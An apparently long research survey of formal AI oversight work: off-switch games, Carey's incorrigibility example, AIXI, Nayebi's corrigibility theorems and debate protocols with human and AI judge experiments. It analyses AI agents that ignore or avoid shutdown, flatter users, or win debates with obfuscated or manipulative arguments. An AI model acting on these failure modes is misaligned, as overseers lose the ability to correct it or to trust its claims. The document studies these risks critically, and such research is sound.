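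This argument assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave robots models with too few or too many features. Robots missing features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

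They also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. With a suitable method of inference, a robot with no missing features should nearly always choose the same action, so if its choices often differ from the orders, its model probably lacks something and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did no lasting harm to the others.

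*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that this kind of test would miss. A robot's software might treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot passes the test because it correctly predicts every time the human chooses the good action, but when it starts acting for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown instructions forever.

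Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus, which makes the robot calculate 2 or 54. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, but it prefers the risky action for both values, so no order can change its choice. The −50 outcome occurs 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

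Adding an off switch does not help because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth 0. It is in the same position as a robot that is certain the action is good. The earlier theorems do not apply because they assume the robot's probabilities are correct given what it has seen.

Carey then considered adding separate code that forces the robot to obey the switch. The human can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This policy is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works, the faulty version does so. Giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing helps only if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward. If avoiding the switch brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch, the robot avoids it again.

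Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors, since its purpose is to work when something else has failed. He suggested a small, verified module that can override the robot and that the robot has a slight incentive to keep.

Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that the original paper never presented it as a finished design. The paper compares the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple model meant to isolate one feature of complicated situations, and names incorrect models as a subject for future work. Defenders could also follow the advice of Milli and colleagues and give the robot a much broader range of hypotheses. Carey answers that reasoning about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers would need shortcuts that are free of serious errors. This objection seems decisive against using a robot's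 uncertainty as the only safeguard, but not against using it alongside an independent switch.

More experience may not correct a wrong model either. Xu, Qu and colleagues (*Epistemic Traps*, 2026) analyse agents that choose rationally but cannot represent the true world. Such an agent adopts the available model that best fits its data, and its own actions determine what data it sees. A language model that cannot distinguish users' approval from accuracy might flatter users, receive approval, and treat the approval as further evidence that it is doing well. Xu and colleagues prove that such behaviour can be stable, and report that experiments on six families of language models matched their predictions.

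### AIXI, the agent that considers every hypothesis

An agent could avoid this trap if it had no hypotheses missing. Marcus Hutter proposed such an agent, AIXI, in 2000. At each step it performs an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it sees:

1. It discards every program that contradicts its experience so far.
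2. It gives each remaining program q a weight of 2^(−length of q), so a program of 100 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits.
3. For each possible plan, it adds up the rewards that the plan would earn under each program, multiplied by the program's weight.
4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total.

No computer can carry out these steps. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify them all. Hutter also defined a computable version, which considers only programs up to a given length and running time. With a length limit of 300 bits, each step would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

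AIXI nevertheless seemed useful as a standard of perfect rationality, because Hutter had proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable environment and better in some. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this result means very little, because every policy has the same property when the comparison includes all computable environments.

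Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI's behaviour depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. AIXI favours hypotheses that can be written as short programs, and a program's length depends on the language. For an agent that only predicts, enough data makes the choice almost irrelevant, but AIXI also decides which data to collect. Leike and Hutter constructed languages in which a very short program describes a world that gives no further reward if the agent departs from a particular policy, such as doing nothing. AIXI then follows that policy for as long as it expects even a small reward from it, and so never discovers that the description is false. Such a language can be constructed for any computable policy, so a claim that AIXI is optimal or safe needs to specify the language.

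A further objection is that AIXI, unlike a real machine, is separate from its environment. It receives observations and sends out actions, but nothing in the environment can affect the computation that chooses those actions. A real AI system runs on a computer that people can edit, copy or unplug. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable programs, and AIXI is not computable, so none of them contains AIXI itself. AIXI therefore has no direct way to represent the possibility that dropping an anvil on its own hardware would stop it from thinking.

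Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call the real situation *embedded agency*. An embedded agent is smaller than the world that contains it, so it cannot hold a complete model of that world. The true hypothesis will normally be missing from those it considers, which brings back the problem Carey described. The agent's choices also result from physical processes in the world, so it cannot treat them as inputs from outside the world.

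AIXI can learn from many kinds of damage, since an injury that reduces its reward is part of its experience, but it can't learn from its own death, which it never experiences. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter proposed modeling death as a state that yields a reward of 0 forever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI avoids death. If the designer subtracts 1 from every ordinary reward, so that they lie between −1 and 0, it seeks death. Subtracting a constant doesn't change how the agent ranks its options while it is alive, so the theory's prediction about an off switch depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale.

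### Nayebi's corrigibility theorems

In the off-switch game, deference is meant to follow from the robot's incentive to learn. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead rewards deference directly. Its target is a definition of corrigibility that Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015. Under that definition, an agent should shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause shutdown, ensure that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

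Nayebi's agent receives five scores:

1. *Deference* is +1 for proposing an action and waiting, and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. *Switch access* falls below 0 if the agent changes the probability that the off switch works.
3. *Truthfulness* is +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* falls below 0 if the agent changes how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
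5. *Usefulness* measures success at the task and lies between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores, with weights α₁ to α₅ that fall steeply enough to stop the lower-ranked scores from outweighing the higher-ranked ones. For example, let B be 1 and the weights 34, 20, 17, 12 and 1. An agent that acts without permission then loses 68 points for deference and gains at most 34 for truthfulness, 12 for caution and 2 for usefulness, a total of 48. Waiting therefore scores at least 20 points higher.

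In a one-round game, Nayebi proves that every agent that maximizes this sum waits for permission, tells the truth and preserves the switch. Unlike the original off-switch theorem, the result holds however irrational the human is and whatever the human can observe. But an obedient agent can still do harm. If the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything, the agent asks for permission, gets it and takes the harmful action. To prove that people benefit, Nayebi must assume that the human shuts the agent down whenever acting would be worse on average.

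Nayebi presents this as the first implementable framework for corrigibility with guarantees over many steps. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) had already described agents that satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' criteria. It also describes one that provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than its designers would like, so the criteria may be incomplete.

Real agents would learn the scores imperfectly and plan imperfectly. Nayebi's second theorem allows for both. If the learned total is never wrong by more than ε_model, and the agent falls short of the best achievable total by at most ε_ctrl, the probability of a safety failure in one round is at most

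(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where the Δs are the margins for deference, truthfulness and caution. With the weights above, the margins can be 20, 20 and 10, so the first factor is 0.2. If both errors are at most 0.01, the agent fails at most 1% of the time.

"Never wrong" is a demanding condition. The paper's abstract mentions mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires a limit on the error for every possible history. Suppose the deference score is correct except on one history in a million, where it gives +1 for acting without permission. Its mean-squared error is 0.000004, but on that one history the total is wrong by 68, which raises the bound far above 1 and makes it useless. An agent that searches for high scores may also be especially likely to find that history. The theorem also measures the agent's shortfall by the *true* scores, which developers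 cannot observe. They could use the learned scores instead, but converting between the two measurements again requires a limit on the worst error.

Nayebi's third theorem covers games with many rounds. The agent discounts the future, so that a reward t rounds away counts only γᵗ as much, for some γ below 1. A mistake in a late round therefore hardly reduces its total, and a nearly optimal agent can make many of them. As a result, the bound on the probability of failure contains the factor

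1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

for a game of T rounds. If γ is 1/3, this is 29,524 for ten rounds and about 1.7 billion for twenty, so the errors would have to be correspondingly tiny.

The theorem also requires each margin to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where S is the largest possible size of one round's total. Otherwise the agent might misbehave now to earn more later. According to Nayebi, suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 in the most favourable case, but the stated conditions seem stricter. The margin for caution is less than α₄, while S is more than 4α₄ because three other weights are larger than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1. This requires γ to be below 1/9, so the agent would give the next round less than a ninth of the weight it gives the current one.

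For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, but clipping all rounds equally is not enough once γ reaches 1/2. If every round's reward is kept between −c and c, good behaviour in one round can gain at most 2c, while the allowance for later rounds is 2cγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2c when γ is 1/2 or more. A more promising defence is that the four safety scores concern only the current step. If an agent judged its safety scores one round at a time, the one-round theorem would apply in each round and the risk would grow only in proportion to the number of rounds. Developers would then have to show that their agent judges safety this way even while it plans ahead for its task.

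Nayebi proposes ways to estimate the scores for today's language models. One could estimate deference from the probability that the model stops when told to, truthfulness by checking its claims against retrieved documents, and caution from changes in its internal representations. Nayebi says that the measures of truthfulness and caution work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), but that agents that use tools for hours will need richer data.

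The theorems would apply only if these estimates matched the formal scores in every situation the model could reach. The theorems define truth for a finite formal language, but a language model writes ordinary prose that can be vague or misleading. They also assume a clear line between proposing an action and performing it, which is hard to draw if a message can persuade someone to act. Any agents the model creates would have to inherit the same scores.

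The model would also have to come close to maximizing the weighted sum. Training rewards a model for high scores on the examples it encounters, but the model may not pursue high scores elsewhere. Nayebi's proposed audit would not show that it does. The audit runs an agent repeatedly for a limited number of steps and classifies it as safe if the estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that broke the rules in one run out of ten would usually pass.

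## Debate theorems that treat the human judge as an oracle

Theorems about debate idealize the human judge, whereas off-switch games and corrigibility theorems idealize the AI agent. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for the judge to answer alone, and the judge decides who wins. Developers would train the systems to win, in the hope that honesty is the best way to do it, and the theorems allow the systems to lie whenever lying helps them win. Since 2018, researchers have made the debaters in these theorems much more realistic, but the judge is still close to an oracle.

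### Unlimited debaters and a judge who never errs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. In one of their examples, two debaters answer the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears this one line of argument and nothing about beaches or the weather. That can be enough to choose between the answers if both debaters are very strong, because each would have raised the strongest points against the other's answer.

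The theory models the human judge as an efficient algorithm. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI system proposes answers, the judge can also handle the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Longer debates can settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, then for every problem in PSPACE there is an efficient judge for whom optimal play by both debaters gives the right answer.

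Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range is wrong too. Bob names a half she got wrong, Alice divides it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime.

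This theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge is slow but never wrong. Irving and colleagues listed these assumptions as gaps in the theory and called the complexity results only analogies. The theorem's reach is partly a drawback, because no practical system can solve every problem in PSPACE. No practical debater will therefore always play optimally, and the theorem does not cover debaters who don't. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would also be honest, but admitted this was "far from a solid argument".

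They also worried that Bob might be unable to refute a false statement that the judge likes, because people tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. The theorem suggests that above some level of competence in the judge, only the debaters' abilities limit what a debate can settle. Experiments are needed to find out whether people reach that level.

In amplification, a related method that Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed the same year, a person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of an AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. In the idealized version, the smaller questions are split again in the same way, which produces a tree of helpers who each do a small job without error. This tree also reaches PSPACE in theory, since one can define the class by either long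 games or deep recursion. Debate can use fewer levels. To find the best of 1,000 destinations, Alice names one and Bob tries to name a better one, whereas a tree of pairwise comparisons needs ten levels. Basic amplification also needs a person who can think of the right smaller questions, while in a debate Bob has to find the weak point.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the example of the primes, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. In 2020 Beth Barnes described what can go wrong when a debater with limited computing power cannot know this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain her example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The example starts with a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors quickly on an ordinary computer.

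Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob has to pick a range, Alice divides it into ten more, and they repeat this. To win, Bob would have to keep picking correctly until a single number remained, which amounts to finding a factor.

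Alice can therefore win with a false claim even though the judge makes no mistakes and Bob knows that she is lying. The 2018 theorem is still true, since an unlimited Bob would find the factor. But with real debaters, Bob's failure to find a flaw is not evidence that there is none. The judge cannot fix this by siding with Bob, because Bob would also fail to find a flaw if x were prime and Alice were telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that such arguments had emerged naturally in earlier experiments, and that amplification has the same weakness.

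### Debates with the whole argument written out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* by making Alice show all her work:

1. Alice writes out every step of her solution.
2. Bob points to one step and says it is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If solving the problem takes T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is only slightly more. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so this theorem does not require the two sides to be equally strong. Bob can find a false step by going through the work himself. Alice's trick with the ranges fails because a full argument that x has no factors would have to cover every candidate and would be far too long to write.

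The debaters, Alice and Bob, must be able to write a complete argument that a person with enough time could check. This restriction means they can no longer settle a huge question by exploring one small part of it. For a large piece of software, Alice would have to document how and why every part works.

This theorem treats human judgment as an oracle. The debaters can accurately predict the oracle's answers but may lie about them, and the judge can query the oracle a few times. IP = PSPACE can fail when there is an oracle, so a single prover is not enough in general, but two competing provers can be.

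Since people disagree, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle that answers as a randomly chosen person would. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions are to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice excludes a study and says that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge polls a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three quarters.

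Random steps give a dishonest debater another way to cheat, a problem that Irving and his co-authors left open in 2018. Alice could choose the "random" outcomes so that each looked plausible but the final result was very unlikely. In the 2024 protocol, each debater secretly picks a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and drops the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If either debater picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does.

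Small errors in estimating people's opinions can still add up over many steps. The theorem therefore requires the task to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probability of every human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. An average meets this condition with a small K, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes does not. If 1,000 people answer and each answer has a 0.1% chance of being recorded wrongly, the share of yes answers will hardly change, but the odd-or-even result will be wrong about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for results this fragile is hardly meaningful.

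The theorem's main attraction is that the number of human judgments depends on K but not on the length of the task. However, the constants are so large that, with the figures in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A tighter proof could probably reduce this number, but the theorem does not yet show that such a debate is practical.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program Lean to check a slightly different version of this proof, so the doubts concern its assumptions. They acknowledge that it may be too generous to assume debaters can predict human judgments very accurately. They also left open what happens if the oracle answers some questions incorrectly.

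### Estimates in place of answers

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, tries to keep the short debates of the 2018 proposal without letting Alice win by obfuscation. Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
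4. They repeat the process with that subclaim, until they reach one that the human judge can settle.

Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses points if she doesn't. In the example with ten ranges, Bob can say that each range has a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she will probably pick a range without one, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to about 1 percentage point, so an obfuscated argument earns her very little.

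Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with limited computing power against whom she gains almost nothing by giving wrong answers. This holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all answers equally likely. It corrects his probabilities whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth, and he needs only a limited number of corrections. But each correction uses the true answers, so the procedure, in their words, "cannot be run". The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but developers would have to hope that training finds one.

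The limit on Bob's size also contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require q to be a small fixed number.

Bob could also be the dishonest one. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on all of 100 true subclaims. Bob can say that exactly one of them is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He then gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, so Alice can catch him in an error of only 1 percentage point on any of them, but his account implies that her claim is certainly false.

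To exclude such cases, the theorem requires stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of flipping when each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. The claim with 100 necessary subclaims has ρ = 100. A claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 if two thirds of them do. An honest Alice needs a stable way to split her claim, and she must know the answers to the subclaims. Without stability, she may lose even when she is right. A good Bob can still defeat false claims, so instability reduces debate's usefulness without making it less safe.

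The original version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mathematical mistake, not a false assumption about the world. Its definition of stability limited changes in the conditional probabilities of subclaims, when it should have limited changes in each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

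The result also depends on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds his best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate this by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In such an equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. Unlike the 2018 theorem, this one allows for imperfect debaters, but only if their imperfections are tiny. Suppose ρ is 4, debates have five levels, and developers want Alice to be right 95% of the time, so that ε is 1%. Then, on all but about 2.4 questions in a million, Alice must have a stable argument whose parts she can all answer. Both debaters must also come within about 2.4 millionths of a point of their best possible average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1.

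### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) returned to unlimited debaters and asked how much of a debate the judge needs to read. They define a problem's Debate Query Complexity as the fewest bits a judge can read, across the question and the debate, and still always decide correctly. For an input of n bits, reading a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of prepared advice for each input length.

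The proof applies the method of writing everything out to the judge's own calculation. After the debate, Alice writes down every step the judge would have taken to decide the winner, and Bob points to a faulty one. If the calculation has m steps, the judge reads log₂ m bits to learn which step Bob means, then three more bits to check it. For a trillion steps, the total is about 43 bits.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of bits the judge reads at around 20 for an input of a million bits. This is close to the minimum for any problem in which every input bit can affect the answer. Choosing at random which bits to read saves at most a few.

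These results assume a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error, and debaters who know that procedure in full so they can write out its steps. A human judge doesn't meet these conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters, judges whose workings nobody can inspect, and questions about human values as open problems. Counting the 20 bits a judge reads is also a poor measure of human effort, since one bit might be the answer to a difficult moral question. The theorem makes it less likely that debates will be too long for humans to oversee, but it doesn't make the individual judgments easier.

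### Penalizing fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for problems with stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob then shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice claims that most published papers on a subject support some statistical assumption. There are 600 papers, and she says that 400 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support it. If her overall claim is false, at most 300 really do, so she must be lying about at least 100 of the 400, or one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the 400 at random. His chance of exposing a lie is at least

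(1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4.

He does not have to know which papers are bad. After 17 such picks, his chance of having missed every lie is below 1%.

Now suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 50 support the assumption. A single lie is enough to make her majority false, so checking one of the 50 at random may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob may need to check them all. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

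Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of errors that would flip the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. In the example with 600 papers, each of the 400 gets a weight of 1/100, and ρ is 4. With 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

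Bob also uses the weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her lies would flip it, so the lies have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. If the debate has d levels, he picks a lie at every level, down to the one the human judges, with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates would catch a false claim with 99% probability. That is a lot of debates for one question, but checking the whole tree would take 78 trillion judgments if every claim had 600 subclaims.

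This protocol improves on prover-estimator debate because it works for every question, not only on average, and because honesty is a dominant strategy, so an honest debater does not need to know or predict what the other will do. Li and colleagues expect this dominance to make training easier and more stable. Bob can calculate the weights from the structure of the argument, so he no longer needs an estimator that only an impossible procedure could construct. Alice must still know the answers to her own subclaims to win honestly. The debaters and the judge must also agree beforehand on how sub-answers combine, and people must be able to tell whether the subclaims would settle the claim.

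The new rules stop the trick with the prime number. "None of these ten ranges contains a factor" has ρ = 10, so Alice loses if the limit is 4. But a true argument of the same form also loses, as does a mathematical proof with 100 necessary steps, which has ρ = 100 even if every step is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give the mathematical parts of an argument to a proof checker and use debate for claims that rest on plenty of uncertain evidence.

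Li and colleagues defend the restriction by saying that people should distrust an argument if every step relies on fuzzy human judgment and one small error could overturn it. This is a reasonable rule about evidence, but it excludes some claims that matter for safety. For example, the claim that a large program has no backdoor is false if any part contains one. Alice could defend such a claim only with overlapping evidence, such as many tests that each cover several parts, so that no single mistake was decisive.

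### The limits of a black-box judge

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on such arguments if it can only ask the judge questions. If a checker asks few questions, there is some set of the judge's answers that it will probably never look at, even though changing them would flip the conclusion. The checker therefore behaves almost the same whether the conclusion is true or false. The proof that IP and PSPACE differ for random oracles uses the same idea. With ρ = 4 and five levels, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 1,004 human judgments, even with an honest Bob to help. Li and colleagues' proof assumes that the judgments at the bottom of the tree all concern different questions.

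Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires relaxing the assumption of a black-box judge. Complexity theorists would ordinarily do this by using the code of the computation, as in the proof that IP = PSPACE. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people, because it would mean reading the code of human judgment. They hope for a weaker assumption, or for a protocol that exploits the limits on Alice's computing power.

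Another option is to assume that the judge's answers have some structure. In July 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi published protocols that need only one prover. According to Li and colleagues, these protocols work if the result still holds when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, or if the answers form a low-degree polynomial. The first condition is a form of stability. The second would allow much stronger proofs, but human judgments have no obvious structure of this kind.

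Calling the judge an oracle idealizes it in two ways. The first is to assume that nobody can look inside the judge, which limits how efficient a debate can be. The second, which is the greater danger to safety, is to assume that the judge's answers are right by definition. A debate theorem shows that the verdict matches what the judge's answers would imply if someone collected and combined them all, so if those answers are wrong, even a perfect debate will reproduce the error. The theorems also cover only the verdict, and Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not constrain everything else a debate conveys.

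### Systematic human error

Random mistakes are fairly easy to handle because asking more people averages them out, but systematic mistakes are harder because most people make the same ones. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes allowing for systematic mistakes by replacing the assumption that people are always right with the assumption that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones.

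Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that rejects at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate reaches a rejected question, he may replace the human judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument would hold under every possible set of errors on at most that fraction of questions.

A complete list of rejected questions would be far too long to write down, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start. The protocol asks this copy whether to reject each question as it comes up, and resets it every time so that earlier questions cannot influence its answers. The protocol also uses random test questions to check that the copy does not reject too many. The copy would need to have worked out its whole strategy in advance, which could be very hard. Irving was unsure how well the idea would work with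 debaters of limited power.

The fraction ε also means little unless we know which questions it refers to. If people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally meet, trained debaters might still steer every debate towards strange questions that make up less than 1% of the normal ones, and people could be wrong about all of them. Developers can instead record the questions that debates reach and measure people's errors on those, but they still have to assume that people rarely err on them.

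Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to AI alignment discussions, objected in a comment that nobody can measure ε for many of the questions that matter. Measuring how often people are wrong requires comparing their answers with the truth, and researchers have no independent way to establish the truth for these questions. Irving had wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, so the objection challenges a central aim of the proposal.

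Irving gave two replies. On some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which provide a partial check. Developers could also raise ε until the debaters stop making progress on useful tasks and then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second method "isn't amazing". It would show how much error the debaters' arguments can tolerate, but not how much error people make, and the theorem requires the tolerance to be at least as large as the human error. Checking against expert teams gives better evidence, but it would miss mistakes the experts share.

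Wei Dai also doubted that many useful arguments could survive even a small ε. Suppose an oracle determines whether computer programs eventually stop, and Alice has to defend its answer for one program. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can overrule all of them. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Wei Dai was unsure how far the analogy applies to human judges, but it suggests that the protocol works best when many unrelated judgments support the same conclusion, which is a demanding form of stability.

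Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought a single error rate was too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or ill, and these mistakes may be largely random. But if someone is manipulating them, for example by flattery, their mistakes can all favor the manipulator. A debater trained to win has a reason to look for such weaknesses, so a judge's error rate may depend on who is trying to persuade them.

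## How real judges perform in debate experiments

In the debate theorems, a false claim loses because the honest debater can steer the argument to a small question that the judge answers correctly. Researchers can test parts of this with questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They can also train debaters to win and measure whether the judge's verdicts become less reliable.

Early results depended on what the judge could see, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when only the debaters could read the text. In that setting, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate as training made the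 debaters stronger. But debaters who quote a hidden text may help just by supplying evidence, and a 2024 study that hid nothing from the judge found no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael also pointed out that the AI judge in one early comparison believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, so debate was being compared with an unusually weak alternative.

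### Human judges

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people online and kept the answers of 507. Only 92 of them judged a plain debate, and another 80 heard from a single adviser. The rest, about two thirds, judged other arrangements, such as group discussions.

Each person in the debate group chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research into them and then concluded they were not viable. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

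Before the debate, 38 of the 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. During the debate, 19 people switched to the true statement and 4 switched away from it. In the other group, one copy of the model argued for a statement that could be true or false, and the person could ask it questions. Of the 80 people in this group, 41 were right beforehand and 39 afterwards, but the group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

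The debates corrected nearly five times as many people as they misled, which supports the premise that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Whether people judged the debates well is less clear, because random guessing would get at least 53 of the 92 right about 9% of the time. The judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because Carro and colleagues had written plausible false statements and had made sure that about half the people held a mistaken view of the general topic. Those people improved the most, from 20% to 44% correct, but most of them were still wrong after the debate.

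The theorems require people to be right only about the small questions that a debate ends on. These short debates never broke the original question into smaller ones, so the 42% who were still wrong don't contradict any theorem. Their errors do show that hearing both sides is often not enough for a person without expertise, even on a question with two possible answers.

Combining verdicts helped somewhat. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority verdict. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their confidence rose.

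No expert checked the statements, and judging them depended more on knowledge than on long reasoning. The debaters were also ordinary models following instructions. Training them to persuade people might have made them much more misleading, but none of the 2026 experiments described here included such training.

### AI judges

Training a model takes far more verdicts than people could supply, so AI models would probably do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several AI models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .068). Three other large models showed no significant change, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about what guessing would give. The large models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from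 the debates but could still be misled by them. Even with its lower score, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two strong models had given different answers, one of them correct. After a standard debate, weaker AI judges picked the correct answer 49.2% of the time, no better than chance. They were correct 62.1% of the time when the two models instead looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers. But this method assumes both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues say a dishonest model would be about as dangerous to it as to debate, so it does not replace a method meant to work even when debaters lie.

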